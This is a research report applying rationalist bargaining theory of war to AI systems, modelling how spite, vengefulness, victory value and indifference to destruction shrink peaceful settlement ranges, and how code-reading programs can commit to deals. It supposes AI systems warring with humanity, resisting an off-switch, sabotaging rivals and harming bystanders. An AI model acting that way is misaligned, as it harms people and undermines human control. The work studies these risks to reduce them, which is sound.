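# Spiteful, punitive and conflict-valuing preferences in AI systems as causes of war

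## Why wars between rational rivals need explaining

Conflict-valuing preferences, such as a wish for revenge or a love of winning, make fighting seem less bad, or even attractive, to whoever holds them. Political scientists have mostly left such preferences out of the theory of war because the wars that puzzled them were between governments that would rather not have fought. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have less reason to leave them out, because developers shape the goals of AI systems only indirectly, through training, and a trained system might not dislike war for the reasons people do. The effect of a spiteful or vengeful system is easiest to see by comparison with the standard theory, which assumes that nobody likes the fighting itself.

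### The bargaining range

When two governments go to war, they end up dividing what they fought over after destroying part of it and killing many people, so both would have done better to agree on the same division beforehand. The political scientist Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most explanations of war don't address this problem. Scholars would point out that no world government stops states from attacking one another, or that each side expected to gain more than it lost, but neither point explains why the two sides did not find a deal that spared them both the losses.

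Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. War has costs cA for A and cB for B, both positive and measured in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. If they settle instead, A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A prefers the settlement if x > p − cA, and B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, or equivalently x < p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those two limits to a war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

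With even odds (p = 0.5) and costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.4 to either side. Any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize is better than war for both. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, and changing the odds of victory only shifts the range up or down. If A would win four times out of five, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. Any deal in that range gives B a small share, but more than it would expect from fighting.

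Fearon measures the costs of war relative to how much each state values the prize, so two states that care little about what they are disputing have high costs even if a war would hurt neither of them much. His result assumes that (1) there is one true probability of victory, whatever each side believes about it, (2) the prize is divisible, and (3) neither side has a taste for all-or-nothing gambles. Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception to the third assumption.

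### How bargaining can still fail

States may fail to reach a settlement within the bargaining range because they do not know where it lies. Each government knows things about its army and its resolve that its rival does not, and it has a motive to misrepresent them, because a state that looks tough gets better terms. Suppose A makes one final demand, which B can accept or answer with war. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A demands 0.6 of the prize, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.8, B will accept only if its costs are high, but A's average payoff is 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 it could get for certain. So A demands 0.8 and runs a 40% risk of a war that neither side wants. B could announce that its costs are low, but it would announce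 the same thing if they were high, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves more generally that costless statements do not change the risk of war as long as A does not pick its demands at random.

His historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at 50%. If "almost certainly" means 90%, and each side expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, Russia would accept no less than 0.8 of the prize and Japan no less than 0.4, which add up to more than the whole. Japan was willing to compromise and could have gained by correcting the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work.

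Bargaining can also fail when both sides see a good deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large enough advantage. If whichever side attacks wins 65% of the time, and costs are again 0.1, then each state needs more than 0.55 of the prize to leave the other alone, and no division gives both that much. Fearon doubts that real states often face so pure a case. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia in this way.

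In the last of Fearon's three mechanisms, the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon found this the least convincing of his explanations because states can compensate each other with money or land, link one dispute to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to share out construction contracts.

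Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose two rivals for a throne have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the throne's value. Fighting gives each side an expected 0.4 of the original value, while a coin toss gives each 0.5. Both therefore prefer the toss to war, even though the throne is indivisible. But the loser of the toss still has an army. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. That leaves two mechanisms, private information and unenforceable promises. This matters for AI because any technology that let rivals bind themselves to a coin toss would also let them settle disputes over things they cannot divide.

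### Why transparency might help AI systems

Mutual transparency is the ability of two agents to inspect each other's code, goals or reasoning and to trust what they see. Governments have nothing like it, but AI systems might, because they are software and one could in principle give a rival a copy of itself to study and test. A rival that could read B's real costs of war would not have to guess them, and bluffing would be pointless for B. A gunslinger whose program visibly rules out shooting first can also credibly promise not to, which Fearon's gunslingers could not do. So mutual transparency seems to remove both causes of war that survive Powell's argument.

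One practical doubt is how a system would know that the copy it received was the real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, raises two more in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) Adopting tools for cooperation may itself be risky early in a race between several developers, and basic computational limits restrict how far agents can disclose information and make credible commitments. The center adds that disclosure and commitment alone cannot solve conflicts that come from failures to coordinate or from what it calls conflict-prone preferences. Clifton makes a related distinction in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* AI systems might fail to avoid a war that is costly by their own standards, or they might fight a war that is costly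 by human standards but not by theirs. In the second case, there is no bargaining failure to repair.

Better information can bring war nearer. Powell points out that most models of war based on private information imply that the war would not happen if both sides knew everything. He doubts that this fits Britain and Germany in the 1930s. British leaders began the decade deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident about whom they were dealing with, and that made war more likely. Powell uses commitment problems to explain cases like this. A rival who simply wanted to fight would produce the same pattern, and outsiders can find it hard to tell such a rival from a commitment problem.

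### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

The fullest application of this theory to AI is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Goldstein. It considers war between people and AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The last condition matters because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. Goldstein argues that both of the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large in this case.

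People and AI systems are likely to disagree about who would win a war because AI abilities are hard to measure. Benchmark scores cannot be converted into a chance of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between people and machines. The two sides may also draw different forecasts from the same facts. Goldstein expects humans in particular to be overconfident. People who think of AI systems as permanently docile tools will put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

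The problem of promises looks even worse because the balance of power would keep moving. Developers add data and computing power, abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may speed up the work of improving AI systems. In Powell's version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, a declining side prefers to fight now when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift the balance, since an AI system would lose power by accepting an off-switch and gain it by winning the right to improve itself.

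Goldstein also worries about how far such a war would spread. Two enemies may both prefer a limited war to a total one. In his example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each and total war only 0.1. But if either expects the other to go all out, its best reply is to do the same. Human enemies have kept wars limited with the help of conspicuous stopping places that apply to both sides, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or coastline to serve as such limits.

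Goldstein therefore proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, more trade between people and AI systems, and perhaps giving AI systems a physical territory or a place in democratic institutions. Mutual transparency would also help, though less than it would between two AI systems, because people might learn to read an AI system's goals while it could not inspect theirs. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how well theories of states apply to AI. It also deliberately sets individual motives aside. Goldstein calls his analysis a worst-case scenario because war may come even when both sides play their best strategy. But both sides in his model still lose by fighting, and it would be worse if one side valued conflict itself.

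### The preferences that the model leaves out

Fearon wrote that war is always wasteful unless states "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake, as a consumption good". He set that case aside, along with the case of leaders who collect the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, which he thought very important in practice. He excluded both because he wanted to know whether war could happen between states that bore its costs and disliked them. Both cases need to be reconsidered for AI systems, because the bargaining range depends on the assumption that war has positive costs for the parties, and whether it does depends on what they value. Four kinds of preference could make that assumption false. The AI systems in the examples that follow are imaginary.

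Spite is valuing a rival's loss for its own sake, whether the loss comes through war or a one-sided settlement. A spiteful trading agent would give up a dollar of its owner's money to make a competitor lose three. A taste for inflicting harm is narrower, because an agent with this taste values the damage done to a rival in a fight. A peaceful transfer would not satisfy the agent, so it would turn down the competitor's money and crash the competitor's servers instead.

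An agent with a punitive preference, or vengefulness, values harm to those it believes have done wrong, even when punishing them brings no later benefit. A vengeful purchasing agent would keep sabotaging a supplier that had once cheated it, long after the two had stopped dealing and with nobody else watching. Deterrence, by contrast, is punishment meant to prevent future offences. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists as an open problem how to avoid reinforcing vengefulness in AI systems without leaving them unable to deter anyone.

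Victory value is the value an agent places on winning a fight, beyond the value of the prize. An AI system that had learned from thousands of war games to value winning for its own sake might prefer conquering a province to receiving it by treaty.

Indifference to destruction means giving little or no weight to what a fight destroys, without ill will or any desire for the destruction. A system that cared only about how many computer chips it controlled would not count burned cities as a loss, as long as the chips survived. It resembles Fearon's leader who goes to war while others bear the costs of war.

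Opposed terminal values are also easy to mistake for spite. Two agents have opposed terminal values when their final goals conflict directly but neither cares about the other's loss as such. If one system wants a valley to remain forest and another wants it covered in data centers, each will work to defeat the other without malice.

Whether AI systems have such preferences and how much difference they would make are separate questions, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. Formal models can show what follows if an agent is spiteful or vengeful, but not whether any agent is. Experiments with people measure how much they will pay to hurt someone, and the record of human wars gives some idea of how often leaders fought for revenge or honor. Researchers have also begun to run experiments on AI systems, including language models playing governments in simulated crises. Incidents with deployed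 AI agents are the most direct evidence, although it is often hard to establish what the agents were trying to do.

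## How hostile preferences change the range of peaceful settlements

In Fearon's model, A would win a war over a prize of size 1 with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. Both sides would rather settle than fight if A gets between p − cA and p + cB, which is the bargaining range. An agent that benefits from the fighting itself has, in effect, a lower cost of war. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* treats a leader's personal rewards from war this way and concludes that the bargaining range disappears if the rewards are large enough.

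An agent's enjoyment of fighting rules out every peaceful settlement only if it is larger than both sides' costs of war combined. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win and war would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. Without any enjoyment of fighting, both would accept a settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. If A would enjoy the fighting by an amount worth 0.15, war is worth 0.55 to A. B would still give up anything short of 0.6 to avoid a war, and A would rather take 0.58 in peace than fight. No offer suits them both once A's enjoyment passes 0.2. An agent that likes war can therefore live in peace with one that dislikes it more, although the other agent has to give up a large share of the prize.

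Whether a rival can buy off an agent with hostile preferences depends on what exactly the agent enjoys. The calculations below start from Fearon's model but are new to this report. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that each side is equally likely to win and that war costs each side 0.1.

### Spite on both sides

A spiteful agent subtracts some part of its rival's payoff from its own. If agents A and B have payoffs uA and uB before spite is counted, A tries to maximize uA − sA × uB, where the weight sA measures how spiteful A is. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to make its rival lose a dollar.

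A settlement that gives A a share x is worth x − sA(1 − x) to A. A war is worth (p − cA) − sA(1 − p − cB), because A now counts B's expected result as well as its own. Comparing the two, A prefers the settlement if

x > p − (cA − sA cB) / (1 + sA)

and by the same steps B prefers it if

x < p + (cB − sB cA) / (1 + sB).

The distance between these limits is the width of the new bargaining range:

(cA + cB)(1 − sA sB) / ((1 + sA)(1 + sB)).

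Spite narrows the range of peaceful settlements in two ways. First, the harm that war does to B offsets some of A's own costs. Second, A values each slice of the prize more because any slice it gains is one B loses, so A will give up less to avoid a war of a given cost. If both sides put a weight of 0.5 on the other's losses, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.067 and runs from about 0.467 to 0.533.

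The range of peaceful settlements vanishes when the product of the two sides' hostility weights, sA × sB, reaches 1, for example when both weights are 1, or when one is 2 and the other 0.5. The two agents are then playing a strictly competitive game, in which their preferences over outcomes are exactly opposed, so no outcome is better for both than another. Making war more destructive therefore doesn't reopen the range. If both weights are 1, even a war that destroyed almost everything the two sides own would leave them with no settlement that both preferred to it, as long as it hurt them equally.

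When two sides' interests partly overlap, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts as conflict any outcome with an alternative that is better for one side and no worse for the other. A war between two agents whose weights multiply to 1 or more would not count, because no such alternative exists, although people living near the battlefield would consider it a conflict.

Economists who study auctions model spite in much the same way. In *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014), a bidder who expects to lose stays in the auction to make the winner pay more. The bidder's payoff is (1 − α) times its own profit minus α times its competitors' profits, so a bidder with α = 0 is selfish and one with α = 1 cares only about reducing its competitors' profits. A spite weight of 0.5 corresponds to an α of one third, and a weight of 1 to an α of one half. Two agents can therefore lose their whole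 bargaining range even when each cares as much about raising its own payoff as about lowering its rival's.

*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) assumes a much milder form of spite, in which agents maximize their own payoff first and harm others only when doing so does not reduce that payoff. Such agents would not change Fearon's range of peaceful settlements. One of them would choose war over an offer worth exactly as much to it as fighting, but its rival could prevent this by offering slightly more.

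The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite more broadly, as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want. Under this definition, A would also want to frustrate B's spite. This does not change how A ranks outcomes as long as sA × sB is below 1. If each side's satisfaction depends on the other's total satisfaction, A's utility is (uA − sA × uB) / (1 − sA × sB), which gives the same ranking as uA − sA × uB because the divisor is positive.

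### One-sided spite and the limits of concession

If only A is spiteful, the width of the range is (cA + cB) / (1 + sA), which shrinks as A's spite grows but never reaches zero. Increasing sA from 0.5 to 3 raises the least A will accept from 0.467 to 0.55 and narrows the range from 0.133 to 0.05.

Spite alone does not eliminate the range of peaceful settlements, because concessions also hurt the rival. Suppose A cares about almost nothing except B's loss. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs B cB, then war leaves B with 1 − p − cB on average. A settlement that gives A a share of p + cB leaves B with the same amount, while A gets more of the prize and avoids its own costs of fighting. A therefore prefers this settlement to war however spiteful it is. A would also accept a slightly smaller share, which B prefers to war.

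This argument assumes that B has enough to concede. Suppose A is much stronger, with p = 0.9, and that a war would cost A only 0.01 but cost B 0.5, because it would wreck things that B owns outside the dispute. B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. That settlement gives A 1 and B 0. War would give A 0.89 and B −0.4 on average, so it is worth 0.89 + 0.4 sA to A. Once sA exceeds 0.275, A prefers war to being given everything in dispute. This is fairly mild spite, since an agent with this weight would pay at most about 28 cents to cost its rival a dollar.

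Linking disputes and making side payments, which Fearon discusses, could partly solve this problem. If A's weight is 1, the war is worth 1.29 to it. B could add a payment worth t from its other possessions, which would be worth 2t to A, once for the gain and once for B's loss. Any payment between 0.145 and 0.4 would then satisfy both. But the payment has to be something that A can use, and B cannot transfer to A the lives it might lose in the war. B could instead destroy some of its own property in front of A, which A would also accept if it were spiteful enough.

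### A taste for inflicting harm

An agent with a taste for inflicting harm would refuse both offers, because it values only the damage it does in the fight. Suppose that each unit of damage B suffers in a war is worth r to A. War is then worth p − cA + r cB to A, and B will still concede no more than p + cB. B's best offer gives A an extra cB on top of the share it would expect to win. Fighting gives it an extra r cB − cA. No settlement suits both if r cB − cA is the larger, which is to say if

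r > 1 + cA / cB.

If the two sides have equal costs, one agent with this taste is enough to close the range once its r exceeds 2. If both have the taste, the range closes once their two values of r add up to more than 2. One-sided spite, however strong, cannot close the range while B still has something to concede.

An attacker that loses little from war and does great damage needs a weaker taste for harm to rule out a peaceful settlement. If war costs A 0.01 and B 0.5, the threshold for r falls to 1.02. It falls much further if B would give up more than the whole prize to avoid war, as in the last example, because B has only the prize to offer. With p = 0.9, fighting is worth 0.89 + 0.5r to A, so A prefers war to the whole prize if r is above 0.22.

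In Fearon's model, raising the damage that B would suffer always widens the range, since B will concede more to avoid a war. If A values each unit of damage to B at r, the width is cA + (1 − r)cB, so more damage narrows the range whenever r is above 1. For example, if r is 1.5 and war would cost A 0.1, the range is 0.05 wide when war would cost B 0.1, and its width falls to zero when war would cost B 0.2. B could therefore make a settlement harder to reach by stressing how much its people would suffer, even though this would be sensible with an ordinary enemy.

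### Vengefulness

A vengeful agent has one of these two attitudes, but only toward those it believes have wronged it. The bargaining range then depends on what the parties believe about the past. Two systems may bear each other no ill will until an intruder damages both their networks and each blames the other. If each then has a spite weight of 0.5, the range between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.067, though neither the balance of power nor the costs of war have changed. Correcting the mistake would restore the range, but unconditional spite doesn't depend on such beliefs, so correcting them wouldn't reduce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes spite toward particular groups, which would leave a system with a wide range against one opponent and a narrow one against another of equal strength.

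Whether compensation can settle a dispute with a vengeful agent depends on what the agent wants. If it wants the offender to be worse off, a large enough payment will settle the dispute, and the formula for spite applies. If it wants to inflict the suffering itself, the formula for a taste for inflicting harm applies, and the agent values payment only for what it adds to its own share.

Bargaining can itself provoke a desire for revenge. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager 2016) describes an experiment in which a large sample of American adults were given a scenario about a resource-rich Arctic territory claimed by both the United States and Russia. The experiment randomly varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each side got. Aggressive talk raised approval of the American president after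 a successful war by 18 percentage points and lowered approval of compromises that gave the United States less than half. The scenario was hypothetical, and the experiment measured public opinion, which affects a president only through political pressure. Still, it shows how an opponent's words can make war more rewarding without changing the territory at stake or either side's military strength. A threat meant to show resolve might also make war more rewarding to a vengeful AI system, if the system treated the threat as a wrong.

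### Victory value

Suppose that winning a war is worth vA to A and vB to B, on top of the prize. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so these values raise what A expects from war by p vA and what B expects by (1 − p) vB. The range closes when

p vA + (1 − p) vB > cA + cB.

If each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.1 of the prize, no peaceful settlement is acceptable to both once each values victory itself, apart from the prize, at more than a fifth of the prize.

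Unlike in Fearon's model, the odds of winning affect the width of the range, because an agent gets its victory value only if it wins. If A values victory at 0.3 and B does not care about it, the range closes once A's chance of winning passes two thirds. A rival could live safely beside such a system while the two were evenly matched, then find that no settlement existed once the system had grown stronger. Even if B trusted A completely, A would still prefer war to anything B was willing to give, so the cause would not be Powell's commitment problem.

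Pain at losing widens the range of peaceful settlements, offsetting the effect of a love of winning. If both sides hate defeat as much as they love victory, the two effects cancel and the width returns to cA + cB. The range then shifts in the stronger side's favor, because that side is more likely to win. So a love of winning is dangerous mainly in agents that do not mind losing much, and an AI system whose training rewarded wins without penalizing losses would fit that description.

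### Opposed goals and a liking for gambles

Two agents can have directly opposed terminal values and keep the whole bargaining range, because neither agent's goal gives it a reason to want war itself. If one system wants a valley to remain forest and another wants data centers there, every hectare that one gets is lost to the other, as in Fearon's model. If each would lose 0.1 of the valley's value by fighting, the range is 0.2 wide.

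The range of peaceful settlements depends on war being costly to both sides. If the second system instead wanted as little forest as possible, and did not care what replaced the trees, a forest fire would be a loss to one side and an equal gain to the other. Suppose a war would leave 40% of the valley forested on average. The forest system would accept only settlements with more than 40%, and the other would accept only settlements with less, so the range would be empty even though neither system is spiteful. But the war would presumably also use up machines and electricity that both systems need for their goals, and any such cost would open the range again.

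A second issue to bargain over can do more for peace than the costs of war do. Suppose a forest system and a data-center system are in dispute over two valleys. The forest system values the northern valley, which has old trees, at 0.8 and the southern one at 0.2. The data-center system values the southern valley at 0.8, because it lies beside a power line, and the northern one at 0.2. A war for both valleys at even odds, with costs of 0.1 to each side, is worth 0.4 to each. Splitting each valley down the middle is worth 0.5. If the forest system takes the north and the data-center system takes the south, each gets 0.8. Both would prefer this trade even if fighting cost them nothing, since war would then be worth only 0.5 to each. The trade works only because the two systems rank the valleys differently. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents' objectives are neither identical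 nor completely opposed in the vast majority of strategic interactions, which suggests that such trades should often exist.

Spite reduces these gains, which is the clearest practical difference between the two preferences. If both systems have the same spite weight s, the trade is better than war by 0.4(1 − s) for each of them. At s = 1 it is no better than war, because each system's displeasure at the other's gain cancels its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that spite could similarly make well-intentioned AI systems less likely to form alliances that could deter dangerous ones.

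An agent that likes gambling might also look like one that likes fighting. Gottfried and Trager found that American voters distinguished much more sharply between getting 30% and 50% of the territory than between getting nothing and 30%. A president who follows their approval would rather gamble on a large share than accept a small one. (Approval also fell when the president negotiated for more than half, so the same voters would favor an even split.) A liking for gambles can block a settlement. Suppose each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, and war is worth 0.4 to each side. Each side would then need about 63% of the prize to do as well by settling, and they cannot both have that much.

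But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each side, and both prefer it to the war. The obstacle is then whether the loser will honor the result, as Powell argued about indivisible prizes. An agent that merely likes risk would accept the toss, but one that values victory itself highly enough would not.

### Indifference to destruction

Indifference to destruction reduces A's cost of war without giving it any benefit. Suppose a war would destroy cities whose loss A would normally count as 0.1, but A gives that loss a weight w between 0 and 1. A's cost of war is then 0.1w. As w falls from 1 to 0, the lower end of the range rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the share A expects to win by fighting. A does not demand more than that, because it gains nothing from the destruction. The range is still 0.1 wide because B's cost of war is 0.1.

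If both sides are indifferent, and the war has no other costs for them, the range narrows to a single point at p. Each side values that settlement the same as war, so neither prefers to fight. Fearon notes that even leaders who bear no costs will have settlements they both prefer to war if they are risk-averse. For example, if each side values a share at its square root, a costless war at even odds is worth 0.5 to each. A quarter of the prize is also worth 0.5, so the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Few wars would be costless even for a system that cared only about computer chips, because some of the chips would probably be in the cities.

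Indifference seldom eliminates the range of peaceful settlements, but it removes most of what normally restrains an attacker and leaves people outside the bargain with no protection. The same calculation applies to a leader who gets a larger share of war's gains than of its risks, a condition political scientists call political bias.

Indifference also changes who gains from peace. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain over resources between humanity and an AI population, and in most of his results the AI side loses nothing if bargaining breaks down. The two can still reach a peaceful agreement, but bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this may be less than they had before AI existed. He shows that when the AI no longer needs anything from people and does not care about them,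 an agreement can leave people at least as well off as before only if they could make the AI lose a larger fraction of its output than the fraction of all resources they need to be that well off. He assumes, but does not derive, that people's ability to do such damage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, an AI system that would lose nothing in a war might be able to leave people much poorer without starting one.

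### How milder hostility makes ordinary bargaining failures worse

With full information and reliable promises, even quite hostile agents would settle within a narrow range of settlements. But a narrower range leaves less room for error. Suppose each side believes it has a 54% chance of winning. Ordinary rivals would each want at least 0.44 of the prize and could easily agree. Two rivals with spite weights of 0.5 would each want more than 0.506, so no division would satisfy both, and their slight overconfidence, which would be harmless without spite, becomes a cause of war.

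Spite also makes promises harder to keep. When either side could gain by striking first, ordinary rivals have no stable division if the attacker's chance of winning is above 60%. For rivals with spite weights of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 53%.

Private information has a similar effect, even when only one side is hostile. Suppose that war would cost A 0.1 and that B's cost could be anything between 0 and 0.2, each value being equally likely. B knows its cost and A does not. A makes a single demand, which B accepts or answers with war, and B is not hostile at all. If A demands 0.5 + z, B fights whenever its cost is below z, which happens with probability z / 0.2. A spiteful A weighs the larger share it gets if B accepts against the risk of a war that hurts both, and its best choice is

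z = (0.5 + s) / (10 + 5s).

Without spite, A demands 0.55 and the risk of war is 25%. With a spite weight of 0.5, A demands 0.58 and the risk is 40%. With a weight of 1, A demands 0.6 and the risk is 50%.

Replacing spite with a taste for inflicting harm gives z = 0.5 / (10 − 5r), up to 0.2. The table compares the two preferences.

| Weight (s or r) | Risk of war if A is spiteful | Risk of war if A has a taste for inflicting harm | Risk if A knows B's cost |
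|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 100% | 0% |

At low weights, spite is more dangerous than a liking for inflicting harm, because a spiteful A also enjoys B's concession and so demands more. At a weight of 1.5, the liking for inflicting harm is more dangerous. An A with that preference chooses war, which is worth 0.55 to it on average, by demanding more than B would ever accept. War is then certain even though the bargaining range is always open, meaning that whatever B's cost of war, both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. If A knew that cost, it could settle and would get 0.6 on average.

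Spite also lowers A's own average material payoff, from 0.5125 without spite to 0.5 with a spite weight of 1. A wins a larger share when B gives in, but it fights more often. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) describes the same trade-off in a model where an agent's attitude to conflict can differ from its material interests, so that irrational toughness brings better bargains but more wasteful conflict.

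The zeros in the last column are an argument for letting AI systems read each other's code. They depend on there being a range of peaceful settlements, and they leave B worse off. When A has to guess B's war cost and is not spiteful, a B with a war cost of 0.2 keeps 0.45 of the prize. When A knows the cost, it can push B down to 0.3, the share B would expect from fighting. B may therefore prefer some risk of war to letting A learn its war cost.

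Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in 2022 that AI systems are unlikely to find conflict costless, and that milder conflict-seeking preferences matter because they aggravate the ordinary causes of conflict. The calculations strongly support the second claim. With a spite weight of 0.5 on one side, the bargaining range is still two thirds of its original width, but the risk of war in the last example rises from 25% to 40%. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same explanation, that a spiteful agent minds destruction less and finds victory more rewarding, and so accepts more risk when it is unsure how its rival will respond.

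The first claim is most convincing for spite. Spite closes an ordinary range only if both sides have it and their weights multiply to at least 1, and few people or institutions seem to value an enemy's loss as highly as their own gain. The claim is weaker for victory value, which closes the range once it exceeds the total cost of the war. If two systems fought by breaking into each other's servers, each might put its own cost at a hundredth of the prize. A victory value slightly above 0.02 on each side would then leave them nothing to settle on.

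## What hostile agents that can read each other's code can agree on

An agent that can read a rival's code can find the rival's promises credible if the code determines whether the rival will keep them. Game theorists study such promises with games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

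### How programs can make promises to each other

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. Fearon's gunslingers are in the same position.

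*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that gets both players their 3 points. It cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate. An owner who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 point. This works in a game played only once, without shared history or an outside enforcer.

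This program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Rival developers are unlikely to run identical code, so Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot and get cooperation in return.

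Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Löb. If a proof system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would have its proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. The argument works even if the two are written in different programming languages.

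FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 5 points. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some programs that look bound to defect against each other cooperate, and some that look bound to cooperate defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare two such designs. The first defects unless it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate, for the same reason that two FairBots do. The second cooperates unless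 it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect, by the mirror image of the same argument. A developer who gave an AI system the more trusting rule could therefore get the worse result.

Programs can also run each other's code instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. He compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

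### Which agreements programs can sustain

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player who defects gets at least that. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain an outcome of a game if and only if it gives each player at least its security level.

The owners can sustain such an outcome by submitting the same program, which contains each player's agreed action and a punishment to use if the other player's code is different. The punishment holds the other player down to its security level, so neither owner gains by switching programs. Neither owner will accept less than its security level, because it could always switch to a program that ignores the other's code and guarantees that much.

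The agreement can be unequal. Suppose B's program always cooperates, while A's cooperates 40% of the time and defects the rest. A then averages 4.2 points and B averages 1.2, which is still more than the 1 point B would get if the agreement broke down.

There are so many possible agreements that the owners may not pick the same one. If A's owner writes a program for the unequal deal and B's owner writes one for equal shares, the two texts differ, so each program punishes the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) examines how programs that read each other might avoid such bargaining failures, including those in military disputes.

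Tennenholtz's programs also make their random choices independently. If two princes claim one throne and each program presses its claim half the time, both press it in a quarter of cases. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) proves a more general theorem in which the players can correlate their choices, so two programs could in effect toss a single coin for the throne. Powell's objection that the loser of the toss still has an army no longer applies if the program controls the army and the other side has read the program.

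These theorems apply unchanged to spiteful or vengeful players, because the payoffs can represent whatever the players value. If two AI systems both prefer some settlement to war, their programs can commit them to it. As the bargaining range calculations showed, hostile preferences determine how many such settlements there are, and reading each other's code does not add any.

### When there is nothing to agree on

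In a strictly competitive game, being able to read each other's code doesn't change the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. The players' preferences are exactly opposed, so their payoffs can be written so that an outcome worth u to A is worth −u to B. Let v be A's security level. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, B's security level is −v. Suppose A gets u in a program equilibrium. Each player gets at least its security level, so u ≥ v and −u ≥ −v. Hence u = v, the ordinary value of the game, which A would also get if neither player could see the other's code.

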